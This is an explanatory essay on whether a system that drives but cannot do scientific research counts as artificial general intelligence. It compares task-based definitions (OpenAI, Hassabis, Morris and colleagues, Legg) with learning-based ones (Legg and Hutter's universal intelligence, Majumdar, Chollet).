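# Whether a system that drives cars but cannot conduct scientific research counts as artificial general intelligence

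## The question and the three cases used to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose abilities are general in the way human abilities are. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, a system built for one task or one closely related set of tasks, such as translating, playing a game or predicting the structure of proteins. A chess program is clearly narrow, and a machine that could learn and do everything a person can would clearly be general. Definitions of AGI differ on the machines in between. Some are based on the tasks a system can already do, and others on how well it acquires abilities that its designers did not give it. A machine that drives cars but cannot conduct scientific research is a useful case for comparing these definitions, because most adults can learn to drive and few of them ever do research.

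The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term "artificial general intelligence." Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how AI research began with the goal of building thinking machines but turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future arms races. It spread only after 2002. That year, according to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the researcher Shane Legg suggested it to Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin as a title for their book on AI with broad, human-level abilities.

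### One description, two machines

The description "drives cars but cannot do research" fits two very different machines. The first, called the driver here, is a hypothetical system that drives on any public road as well as a competent adult and does nothing else. It cannot hold a conversation, fill in a form or make a cup of coffee, so research is only one of many things it cannot do. IBM's explainer on AGI follows ordinary usage in giving the models that power self-driving cars as an example of intelligence limited to a specific domain.

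*What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, points out that a scientist in the 1960s might well have thought a car as capable as Google's marked the arrival of AGI, since it acts on its own, at speed, in a complex and uncertain world. According to MIRI, Google's engineers used "cheats" that such a scientist might not have thought of, such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance.

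The generalist without science can do most ordinary human tasks, including driving, but cannot conduct research on its own. It might cook, keep a firm's accounts and mind a shop, but never produce a scientific finding. This case is much harder to judge than the driver, because the same description fits most adults. Anyone who denies that this machine is AGI must explain why people who do no research still count as generally intelligent. Perhaps the difference is that those people could have learned to do research and the machine could not.

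So a person can consistently hold that a system that only drives is not artificial general intelligence but that a generalist system that cannot do scientific research is. Some disagreements over the question probably arise because people have different systems in mind.

The third case, the researcher that cannot drive, does research and most desk work but cannot drive a car. It is meant to catch definitions that give a sensible verdict for a bad reason. If a definition excludes the generalist without science because AGI must do everything a person can do, it also excludes a machine that makes discoveries all day but cannot drive. A definition that requires only intellectual work excludes the driver, which looks right, but includes the researcher that cannot drive, which some people will find odd. Considering only machines that drive but lack science would not reveal these consequences. Anyone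 who excuses one of the two gaps but not the other has to explain why driving matters less than science, or more.

Today's language models, which work mostly through text and images on a computer, resemble this third machine more than the driver, and common usage of "AGI" has moved towards it too. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions dropped physical abilities once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation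 that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, and by that definition an inability to drive hardly matters. Gubrud's 1997 paper set no such limit and listed running a mine and piloting an airplane among the jobs such machines would take over.

### What "cannot" can mean

The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means that a system does not currently do something. A teenager who hasn't had lessons cannot drive, but we don't judge the teenager's intelligence by that. Similarly, a machine may be unable to conduct research only because it hasn't been trained in laboratory methods.

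A much stronger claim is that the system could not learn to do research, whatever experience it had. Under some definitions, only this inability disqualifies a system. Wang quotes a formulation that he and Goertzel published in 2007, under which an AGI need not solve every kind of problem but has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, likewise locates general intelligence in the ability to acquire and improve skills, rather than in the number a system already has. By that standard, a generalist that cannot yet do science fails only if no amount of study would enable it to.

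The scope of "could learn" is unclear. Engineers can redesign a driving system's software and give it different data so that it plays chess, but few people would say that the driver had learned chess. Voss addresses this by requiring that a system pick up new abilities without changes to its program, largely by exploring and experimenting for itself. This condition is demanding, and far more machines would meet a looser one. A definition must therefore specify how much outside help a learner may have, which many definitions leave out.

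Finally, "cannot" may mean that the system is not allowed or not equipped to do the thing. A driving instructor who breaks a leg or is banned from driving still knows how to drive. A language model with no cameras and no connection to a steering wheel cannot drive, but this does not show whether it could with the right equipment. Similarly, a research system without access to a laboratory cannot run a chemistry experiment, however good its ideas. Voss, however, considers some equipment essential, and lists senses and some means of acting on the world among the core requirements of general intelligence, although he allows that world to be virtual.

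MIRI describes an "employment test" for human-level AI, proposed by Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, that came to involve the same distinction between doing a job and being able to do it. Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs people ordinarily do. He later required only that they be able to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone uses them to do so, partly because many present jobs will vanish anyway, as making buggy whips did. This change matters for the test cases because a machine keeps its abilities even if a law bars it from the road or the company that owns it withholds a laboratory.

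The fact that a machine has never done research does not show why. It may lack training, be limited in what it can learn, or lack access to the equipment it needs. Distinguishing between these explanations requires further evidence, such as a trial in which the machine is given training and equipment.

### Breadth and quality

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, played superbly but did nothing else. The driving system is similarly narrow, and it would not become more general even if its accident rate fell to a hundredth of a person's.

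Increasing one of the two quantities can even reduce the other. Voss argues that if Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses, it would not have become champion, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, the driver, though narrower, might well drive better than the generalist without science.

MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs into one system. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI concedes that this profile is not so different from that of a particular human being, who is also poor or middling at most things. But it denies that the Kludge AI has general intelligence, because the system would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary problems or apply what it learned in one domain to another. In MIRI's view, adding a chess program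 and a translator to the driving system would therefore bring it no closer to AGI. That conclusion is harder to reach with a definition that only counts tasks, at least once the list gets long.

No machine will be general without limit. Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, calls the word "general" problematic because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, though some systems are more general than others. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems require different abilities and some abilities are in tension. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If Gopnik is right, whether the driving system counts as AGI depends only on how people decide to use the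 term. If Goertzel is right, there is a real scale of generality, but someone still has to choose how general a system must be to count as AGI.

### What counts as driving

Engineers commonly describe how much of the driving a machine does with a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The scale runs up to Level 5. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns Levels 3 to 5 to systems that perform the complete task of driving, rather than only help or warn a human driver. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take over on request.

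Level 4 removes that need under stated conditions. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces older SAE wording, in which a Level 4 system handles every aspect of driving, even if a human fails to respond to a request to intervene, but only in particular driving modes. These limits are called the operational design domain, and the system is not guaranteed to work outside them. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains the domain as when and where a feature is designed to function, such as in freeway traffic jams or in one neighbourhood in good weather.

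Level 5 has no such limits beyond those of human drivers. The older wording requires full-time driving under all road and environmental conditions "that can be managed by a human driver". A Level 5 car must therefore handle an unmapped farm track in the rain if an ordinary person could, but it need not cross a flooded valley that no human driver could cross.

The driver is defined as a Level 5 system that also drives as well as a competent adult. The skill requirement is separate because the levels describe who does the driving and where, not how well. A driverless taxi that works only in certain districts is Level 4, so it has less breadth than the driver even if it is safer within those districts. Reaching Level 5 may require abilities that are useful well beyond driving, such as interpreting a police officer's improvised hand signals, but the driver is assumed to have reached it and to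 be able to do nothing else.

### What counts as research

The main steps of research are familiar, although research has no scale like SAE's. A chemist, for example, might find that her catalyst works well in winter and badly in summer. She has to recognize that this is worth explaining and choose it over other problems. She forms a hypothesis, such as that moisture in the air damages the catalyst, and predicts from it that dry batches should work equally well in both seasons. She designs and runs an experiment that could prove her wrong, then judges the result. If the dry batches also do badly in summer, either the hypothesis is false or the drying did not work, and she must decide which is more likely and what to try next.

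Autonomous scientific research means doing all of this, from choosing the question to judging the result, without a person directing the steps. Someone else may pay for the equipment, as with most human scientists. A program that fits a curve to the chemist's measurements, or a robot that mixes her batches, does only part of the work and does not meet the definition. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, reports an argument that current systems still depend on people to prepare the training data and to formulate the problem, which is the first step of research.

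This makes the standard for research stricter than the standard for driving in one respect. A Level 5 car still counts as driving itself when a passenger chooses the destination, but a research system that receives its question from a person has had an important part of the research done for it. A reasonable objection is that doctoral students often receive their questions too, and they are still considered to be doing research. This suggests that a claim that a system "cannot conduct research" should always specify which step is missing. A machine that can test any hypothesis but never thinks of one is closer to a scientist than the driving system is, though neither can conduct research in the strict sense.

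### What the evidence can settle

If AGI is defined as a system that can do every task people do, then the driver and the generalist without science both fail to qualify, and no experiment could change that. But the definition doesn't establish that this is the right way to use the term, or that such a system exists.

Evidence of what machines do comes from tests and from systems in use, and both need careful reading. Mitchell warns that a machine that scores well on an exam written for people will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same score could do. IEEE adds that success on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, does not reveal the method behind it, and the method matters for judging whether the ability will carry over to something new. Wang notes that claims about a system's capability often rest on one instance. A single trip across a city is weak evidence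 of Level 5 driving, and one published result is weak evidence that a system can do science. Long records from systems in daily use are better evidence, but only for the conditions in which people have let the systems operate.

Surveys of experts and public announcements that AGI has arrived are evidence about how people use the word. Wang considers such announcements only personal opinions as long as there is no consensus on how to measure a machine's intelligence. That seems right about the machines, but opinions do bear on what the word means. If hardly any researchers would call the driving system an AGI, a definition that counts it as one departs from ordinary usage, and its defenders need to explain what they gain by that.

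## Definitions that count tasks: all human tasks, most of them, or a broad range

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Task-list definitions, which count what a system can already do, settle these points differently, so the same machine can pass one definition and fail another.

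### All human cognitive abilities

A table of sample definitions in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a very strict one, which places AGI at the point where an AI can perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". All three cases fail this definition because each has at least one gap. The researcher that cannot drive fails even if driving doesn't count as a cognitive skill, because it does most desk work but not all of it.

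Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, does not require AGI to beat the smartest people, but he still requires it to have every human cognitive ability. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him in February 2026 defining AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can". He also proposed an "Einstein test", which would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test makes science the decisive ability and sets a standard that nearly every working scientist would fail. A system that can do research but cannot drive might make sound discoveries for years and still not pass.

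The test also doesn't match the definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities. Hassabis said that a system that passed would be AGI, but a machine that derived general relativity and could do nothing else would lack most of those abilities.

The answer also depends on whether a definition lists abilities or tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework, classifies the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Memory and reasoning are abilities, while research is a task that draws on many of them. It is hard to imagine a machine that has every such ability at a human level and still cannot do research after suitable training. So if the generalist without science lacks only training, it could pass a complete list of abilities but fail a complete list of tasks.

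### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that falls short at some kinds of work can still meet this definition, depending on how much of all economically valuable work they make up.

Rough mid-2020s estimates for the United States, which are not official counts, are enough to compare the two gaps. Of about 155 million wage and salary jobs, about 4 million (2.6%) consist mainly of driving trucks, delivery vans, buses or taxis. Scientists in the life, physical and social sciences, together with their technicians, hold about 1.4 million (0.9%). These figures leave out self-employed drivers, as well as the engineers and academics who do research under other job titles.

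The conclusion holds even if these numbers are far off. If five times as many people drove for a living, driving would still make up only 13% of jobs, and five times as many scientists would make up less than 5%. "Most" means more than 50%, so a system that can only drive falls far short, even if we ignore the loading, paperwork and help for passengers that many driving jobs include. A generalist system that cannot do science misses too few jobs for that gap to disqualify it, but it must still outperform people at the rest, not just do the work adequately.

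However, the charter's wording is about valuable work, and counting jobs gives every job equal value. Weighting jobs by pay changes little, since scientists' share would rise to about 1.8% if they earned twice the average wage. Counting the long-run value of discoveries, such as a vaccine that saves lives for decades, would give research far more weight, perhaps enough to exclude the generalist. But nothing in the charter suggests that OpenAI meant this.

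A system that does research but cannot drive also doesn't cook, nurse, clean or build, so driving is a small part of the problem. If all such work counts, a machine confined to desk work may well fall short of "most". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can drop research for many reasons. But if Morris and colleagues are right, the system easily meets the threshold of "most".

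Morris and colleagues also object to the charter's wording because some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They further object that a standard based on economic value seems to require someone to put the machine to work. Nilsson dropped that condition from his employment test.

Measures based on money alone are worse at detecting generality. METR notes that some definitions use economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits. A large enough fleet of driverless taxis might earn that, and the driving system would then count as AGI although it could do nothing else. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. Shane Legg, another co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, objects that a trading algorithm might pass this test without being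 able to do anything else (Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, 2025).

Nilsson's employment test avoids that problem by assessing jobs one by one. For Nilsson, human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He wanted researchers to achieve this with general-purpose systems that people could teach, not a separate program for each job. MIRI suggests making the test concrete with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence.

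The driver would pass the driving part of one exam. The generalist succeeds if passing most of the exams is enough. If a machine must pass them all, the generalist fails if the list includes research chemistry, and the researcher fails because it cannot drive a truck. MIRI calls such a test a bit "unfair" because it doubts that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

### A wide range of non-physical tasks

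Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions and proposed a grid that classifies systems by generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance rises from Level 1 ("Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person) to Level 5 ("Superhuman", better than everyone). The levels in between, "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional", require a system to match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. A system counts as general if it can do a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help.

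"Levels of AGI" says that cars with SAE Level 5 automation would likely be "a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI". The paper's levels measure skill, which SAE's do not, so a system that drives only as well as a competent adult would probably rate lower, at "Competent" or a little above. Driving better would raise its level, but it would still be narrow AI.

Excelling at one scientific task doesn't make a system general either. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than top scientists can, at the highest level of narrow AI. They count it as narrow because it performs a single task.

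The generalist without science is harder to classify. "Competent AGI", the level that "Levels of AGI" suggests best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, requires at least median skilled performance on most cognitive tasks. Research makes up only a few of those tasks, so the generalist can qualify without being able to do any of it. Its performance on each task is compared with that of people who have the relevant skill, so it gets no credit for doing research as well as the average adult, who does none. It must also be able to learn new skills, so it does not qualify if the reason it cannot do research is that it cannot learn anything unfamiliar.

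Morris and colleagues do not say exactly how many tasks are enough. They expect the threshold to be a "very high percentage" of a future test, but probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without performing consistently at everything. They also write that a system that passes the majority of such a test can count as general for practical purposes, and that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot would show that the system is not AGI. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the majority standard but fail the other two. A generalist system that cannot do scientific research probably meets all three, because research is a small share of cognitive tasks and most people don't do it.

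### Degrees of generality from G.0 to G.5

Two columns leave a large gap between a chess program and a machine that can do most things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality into six levels and rates four real systems. The last column of the table applies the paper's wording to the three test cases.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems they rate | Test cases |
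|---|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games | A Waymo driverless car | The driver |
| G.3 | Tasks in different domains that need different cognitive capabilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None |
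| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive task domains | None | The generalist without science; the researcher that cannot drive |
| G.5 | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains | None | None |

The Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo because driving involves several tasks, including planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. It ranks below both chatbots because those tasks all belong to driving and navigation. The hypothetical driving system is also at G.2. It can use any road, while a Waymo car operates only in certain places, but more roads do not add a new domain.

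Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals separately from generality. They give the Waymo car 4 on all three scales, and ChatGPT-3.5 2 for autonomy, 2 for effect on the world and 3 for complexity of goals. A self-driving car can therefore seem more like an independent agent than a chatbot does and still be less general. People who feel that a driverless car must be close to AGI may be responding to its autonomy.

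The results depend on where one draws the boundaries between domains. A Waymo car fits G.2 because it uses its capabilities only to drive, and cannot, for example, predict what a customer will do in a shop. One could argue for G.3 by counting reading a road scene, predicting what a cyclist will do and weighing speed against safety as different cognitive capabilities.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree and do not say at which level AGI begins. The driving system does not qualify whether AGI begins at G.4 or G.5. The generalist that cannot do science and the researcher that cannot drive both qualify if it begins at G.4, but not if it begins at G.5.

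### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Legg defines two levels of AGI, and only the higher one requires the ability to do scientific research. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Full AGI can do everything possible with human cognition, including the exceptional feats of people who invent new theories in physics or write great symphonies. Legg defined minimal AGI in nearly the same words in an earlier interview, available in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, so he did not devise the definition to suit recent models.

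Legg sets the lower bar because many people would fail a higher one. If ordinary people have general intelligence, a machine should not need exceptional ability to qualify. Under this definition, a generalist system that cannot do scientific research can be a minimal AGI but not a full one. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI”*, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

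Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the system attempts a large set of cognitive tasks for which testers know typical human performance, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team, which may inspect the system's inner workings, spends a month or more looking for another cognitive task that people typically can do and the system cannot. If the team finds none, Legg would accept the system as AGI for most practical purposes. This test is much stricter than requiring "most tasks", although it covers only tasks that people typically can do.

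The second stage could cause trouble for the generalist because people use parts of the scientific method in ordinary life. Someone whose flashlight doesn't work, for example, suspects the battery, changes it and checks again. If the generalist cannot do research because it cannot form and test a hypothesis, the team should soon find everyday problems it cannot solve. If it can form and test hypotheses and only lacks the knowledge or persistence for a long investigation, it should pass. Legg's definition therefore requires the reasoning used in research, but not the ability to conduct research.

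Hassabis works at the same company as Legg, but his standard of "all the cognitive abilities" is close to Legg's full AGI. He would presumably reject a generalist that Legg would accept as minimal AGI.

### Whether driving is a cognitive task

Driving is far more typical of people than research, at least in countries where most adults drive. If driving is a cognitive task, a system that does excellent research but cannot drive fails even Legg's lower bar. By that standard, a general system that cannot do research would be closer to AGI than one that makes scientific discoveries but cannot drive.

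Morris and colleagues would avoid this result by excluding physical tasks. They use "cognitive" to mean non-physical, and argue that physical abilities make a system more general but should not be required for AGI. One reason is that most definitions already focus on cognitive tasks. They add that robots seem to lag behind other AI. This is a reason to expect AGI without a body sooner, but it does not show that bodily skill is irrelevant to intelligence. They also accept that a system may first need experience in the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks.

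If a definition strictly excludes physical tasks, including driving, a system that only drives gets no credit towards AGI, and a system that does research is not penalised for being unable to drive. But driving does not fit neatly into the category of physical tasks. The movements are small, and people with very different bodies can make them using adapted controls. Most of the difficulty lies in seeing what is happening, predicting what others will do and choosing an action in time. Someone driving the car remotely from an office, using a camera, would do much the same mental work.

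Legg's examples support this point. In the 2025 interview, he listed visual reasoning among the weaknesses of AI systems at the time. A person who sees a red car and a blue car understands that the blue one may look smaller only because it is farther away, but the systems were less reliable at this. Legg counted that as a cognitive failure, and drivers constantly make the same kind of judgment.

It therefore makes sense to separate the judgment in driving from the control of the vehicle. Suppose the researcher can watch a recording from a car, explain who should go first at a junction and predict that a child may follow a ball into the road, and cannot drive only because nobody has connected it to a car or because it responds too slowly. Under a definition limited to cognitive tasks, the missing connection should not count against it, though the slowness might if the definition sets time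 limits. If it cannot understand the recording, it lacks an ability that most people have, and that still counts against it even if "driving" is removed from the list of tasks.

Some definitions include physical tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five challenges for AGI, including cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen. The others are to understand a film, understand a novel, write a bug-free 10,000-line program and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Neither driving nor research is on the list. The generalist that cannot do science might pass if it could program well enough, while the researcher would fail the cooking task unless it had a suitable body. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but passing all five might not be enough to show that it is.

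### One person or all of humanity

"Human-level" can refer to what one person can do or to everything that any person can do. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego used the first meaning in a 2026 Comment in *Nature*. As Johnson reports for the university, they argue that no individual can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence cannot require mastering all of them. In their view, it requires ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too".

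They support this with three tiers of evidence. The first consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in multiple domains. The third, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs that few humans achieve. They judge that leading language models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

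The driver fails at the first tier because it cannot hold a conversation. The generalist without science passes that tier, and passes the second if it can solve advanced problems that other people set. The researcher that cannot drive passes both. Ordinary research has no obvious place in this scheme. The chemist who finds out why her catalyst fails in summer chooses her own question, so she does more than solve a set problem, but she does not revolutionize chemistry. Because the tiers name only set problems and revolutionary breakthroughs, a reader can easily excuse a machine from great discoveries and overlook whether it can do a modest study on its own.

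Chen and his co-authors also deny that AGI needs motor skills. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and whose physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. This is a good argument against requiring a machine to turn a steering wheel. But Hawking could presumably have told a driver when it was safe to pull out, so his example doesn't support counting a machine that cannot understand traffic as AGI.

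Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, quotes the philosopher Edward Feser's reply to the article. Feser objects that the four academics offer no serious definition of intelligence and that their tiers amount to "a stale appeal to the Turing test", in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. He argues that such a test shows what would lead people to judge a machine intelligent, but cannot distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, would define AGI by what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Feser's objection has little bearing on whether AGI must be able to do research, because if he is right, even a machine that drove, cooked and made discoveries could be only simulating intelligence.

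Legg also compares AI with an individual person, but he disputes the conclusion that AGI has arrived. In September 2026, he called that declaration premature, despite recent claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He was not answering the *Nature* article, but his test is stricter than the one it uses. Chen and his co-authors look for strong performance across many domains, while Legg rejects a system if it fails at any cognitive task that people typically can do. A model with a gold medal in mathematics could meet the first standard and fail the second because it could not learn a new job over several months.

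Aguilera Briones examined a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He considered five families of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the count is not independent confirmation, but it illustrates how much the verdict can depend on the definition when the evidence stays the same.

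Comparing a system with an individual also leaves out much of what that individual could do. MIRI doubts that anyone could pass a long list of vocational exams, but thinks it quite possible that many unusually skilled people could pass all or nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. We cannot tell from a list of present abilities whether a generalist system that cannot do science has similar potential.

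## Definitions that ask what a system can learn

Under learning-based definitions, whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence depends on what it can learn rather than what it can already do. If it cannot drive or conduct scientific research, that matters mainly as evidence of how well it can learn.

### A score across all environments

Legg defines minimal AGI by comparison with typical people, but a measure of intelligence he published much earlier with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter does not refer to people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence, reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

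An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game or a stretch of road. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. The agent is not told the rules and has to find out what brings rewards, so an agent that cannot learn will do badly in most environments. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, and an agent's score in that environment is the total reward it can expect to collect.

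There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. (For comparison, a string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have a very high one.) Each extra bit halves the weight:

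Universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × the agent's score in that environment

The weights are meant to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. An agent that usually expects the simpler pattern will do better across environments weighted this way.

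An invented example with five environments shows what the formula implies for the test cases. Their K values are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with driving at 6 and research at 7, so their weights are in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, which adds up to 31. A perfect driver that scores zero everywhere else gets 2/31 of the maximum, or 6%. A generalist that scores 0.6 everywhere except in research, where it scores zero, gets 58%. A researcher that scores 0.6 everywhere except in driving, where it scores zero, gets 56%. Either of these last two would get 60% if it scored 0.6 in every environment.

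Legg and Hutter similarly expect Deep Blue to have very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That program would lose every chess game to Deep Blue, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. By the same reasoning, it would outrank the driving system, even though it could not drive a car.

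Real driving and real research would have far higher K values than 6 and 7. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the measure because an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a K of 100 or less, although almost all environments have a higher K. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, surely too short to describe city traffic or a chemistry laboratory. In the real measure, then, being unable to drive or do research would barely lower a system's score unless the cause also made the system worse at simple puzzles.

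The measure has no threshold at which AGI begins, so nobody can tell whether the 58% in the example is enough. A typical person's score cannot serve as the threshold because nobody knows it. Legg and Hutter leave open how well people would do, since much of the human brain is adapted to information from human senses. Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score either, because no program can compute K in every case. Testers could only estimate the score from a sample of environments.

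### How the weights change the ranking

K also depends on the "reference machine" that runs the programs, which is roughly the choice of programming language. Changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which matters little for a long description. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a five-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of 32.

The table repeats the example with two other sets of weights. The middle column swaps the K values of driving and the simplest environment, as might happen on a machine with built-in instructions for traffic. The last column lowers driving's K further, to 1, and keeps the middle column's other values.

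| System | Driving at K = 6 | Driving at K = 3 | Driving at K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | 6% | 52% | 81% |
| The generalist without science | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| The researcher that cannot drive | 56% | 29% | 11% |

The driver rises from last place to first without learning anything. This case is artificial, but the problem is general. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, some choice of weights brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. One of their constructions gives a very large weight to an environment that stops all rewards forever as soon as the agent departs from the chosen behaviour. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

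Hutter co-wrote both papers. In the earlier one, he and Legg acknowledged that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems if the machine was simple. They may well be right, since the machines in the later proofs are contrived. But researchers have not agreed on what makes a reference machine natural, so the driver's low score is only as convincing as the argument for the weights used to calculate it.

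Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that any coherent definition will have this dependence. He treats AGI as relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. In his view, the claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false unless these are specified.

One of Majumdar's nine conditions for AGI is breadth, which requires a system to succeed at nearly all tasks drawn from the chosen mix. Suppose a system may fail at 5% of the tasks. The generalist, which fails only at research, has enough breadth if research makes up 1% of the tasks, but not if it makes up 6%. The driver has enough breadth only if at least 95% of the tasks are driving.

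Majumdar also writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. His proof doesn't show this for every system, because it requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. In the example, research would have to rise from 1% of the tasks to more than 5% before the generalist failed. Only a system whose failure rate was already at the limit would be as fragile as he claims.

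People who talk about AGI usually have in mind a rough mix of the tasks that people do. That rules out a mix that is 95% driving, and so excludes the driving system, but it is too rough to determine whether research should count for 1% or 6%.

### Three levels of generalization

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, accepts that intelligence has to be measured over some range of tasks and chooses the human range. He rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of putting all intelligence on one absolute scale. He thinks people can so far assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks that matter to humans.

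He classifies systems by how well they handle situations that neither they nor their developers have encountered. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position does not generalize, because no position is new to it. "Local" generalization means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones.

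"Broad" generalization is the ability to handle a category of related situations, including some the developers could not have foreseen, without further human help. Chollet's examples are a Level 5 self-driving car and a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. "Extreme" generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he considered humans, and possibly some other species, the only examples. He reserves "generality" for extreme generalization across the range of human experience.

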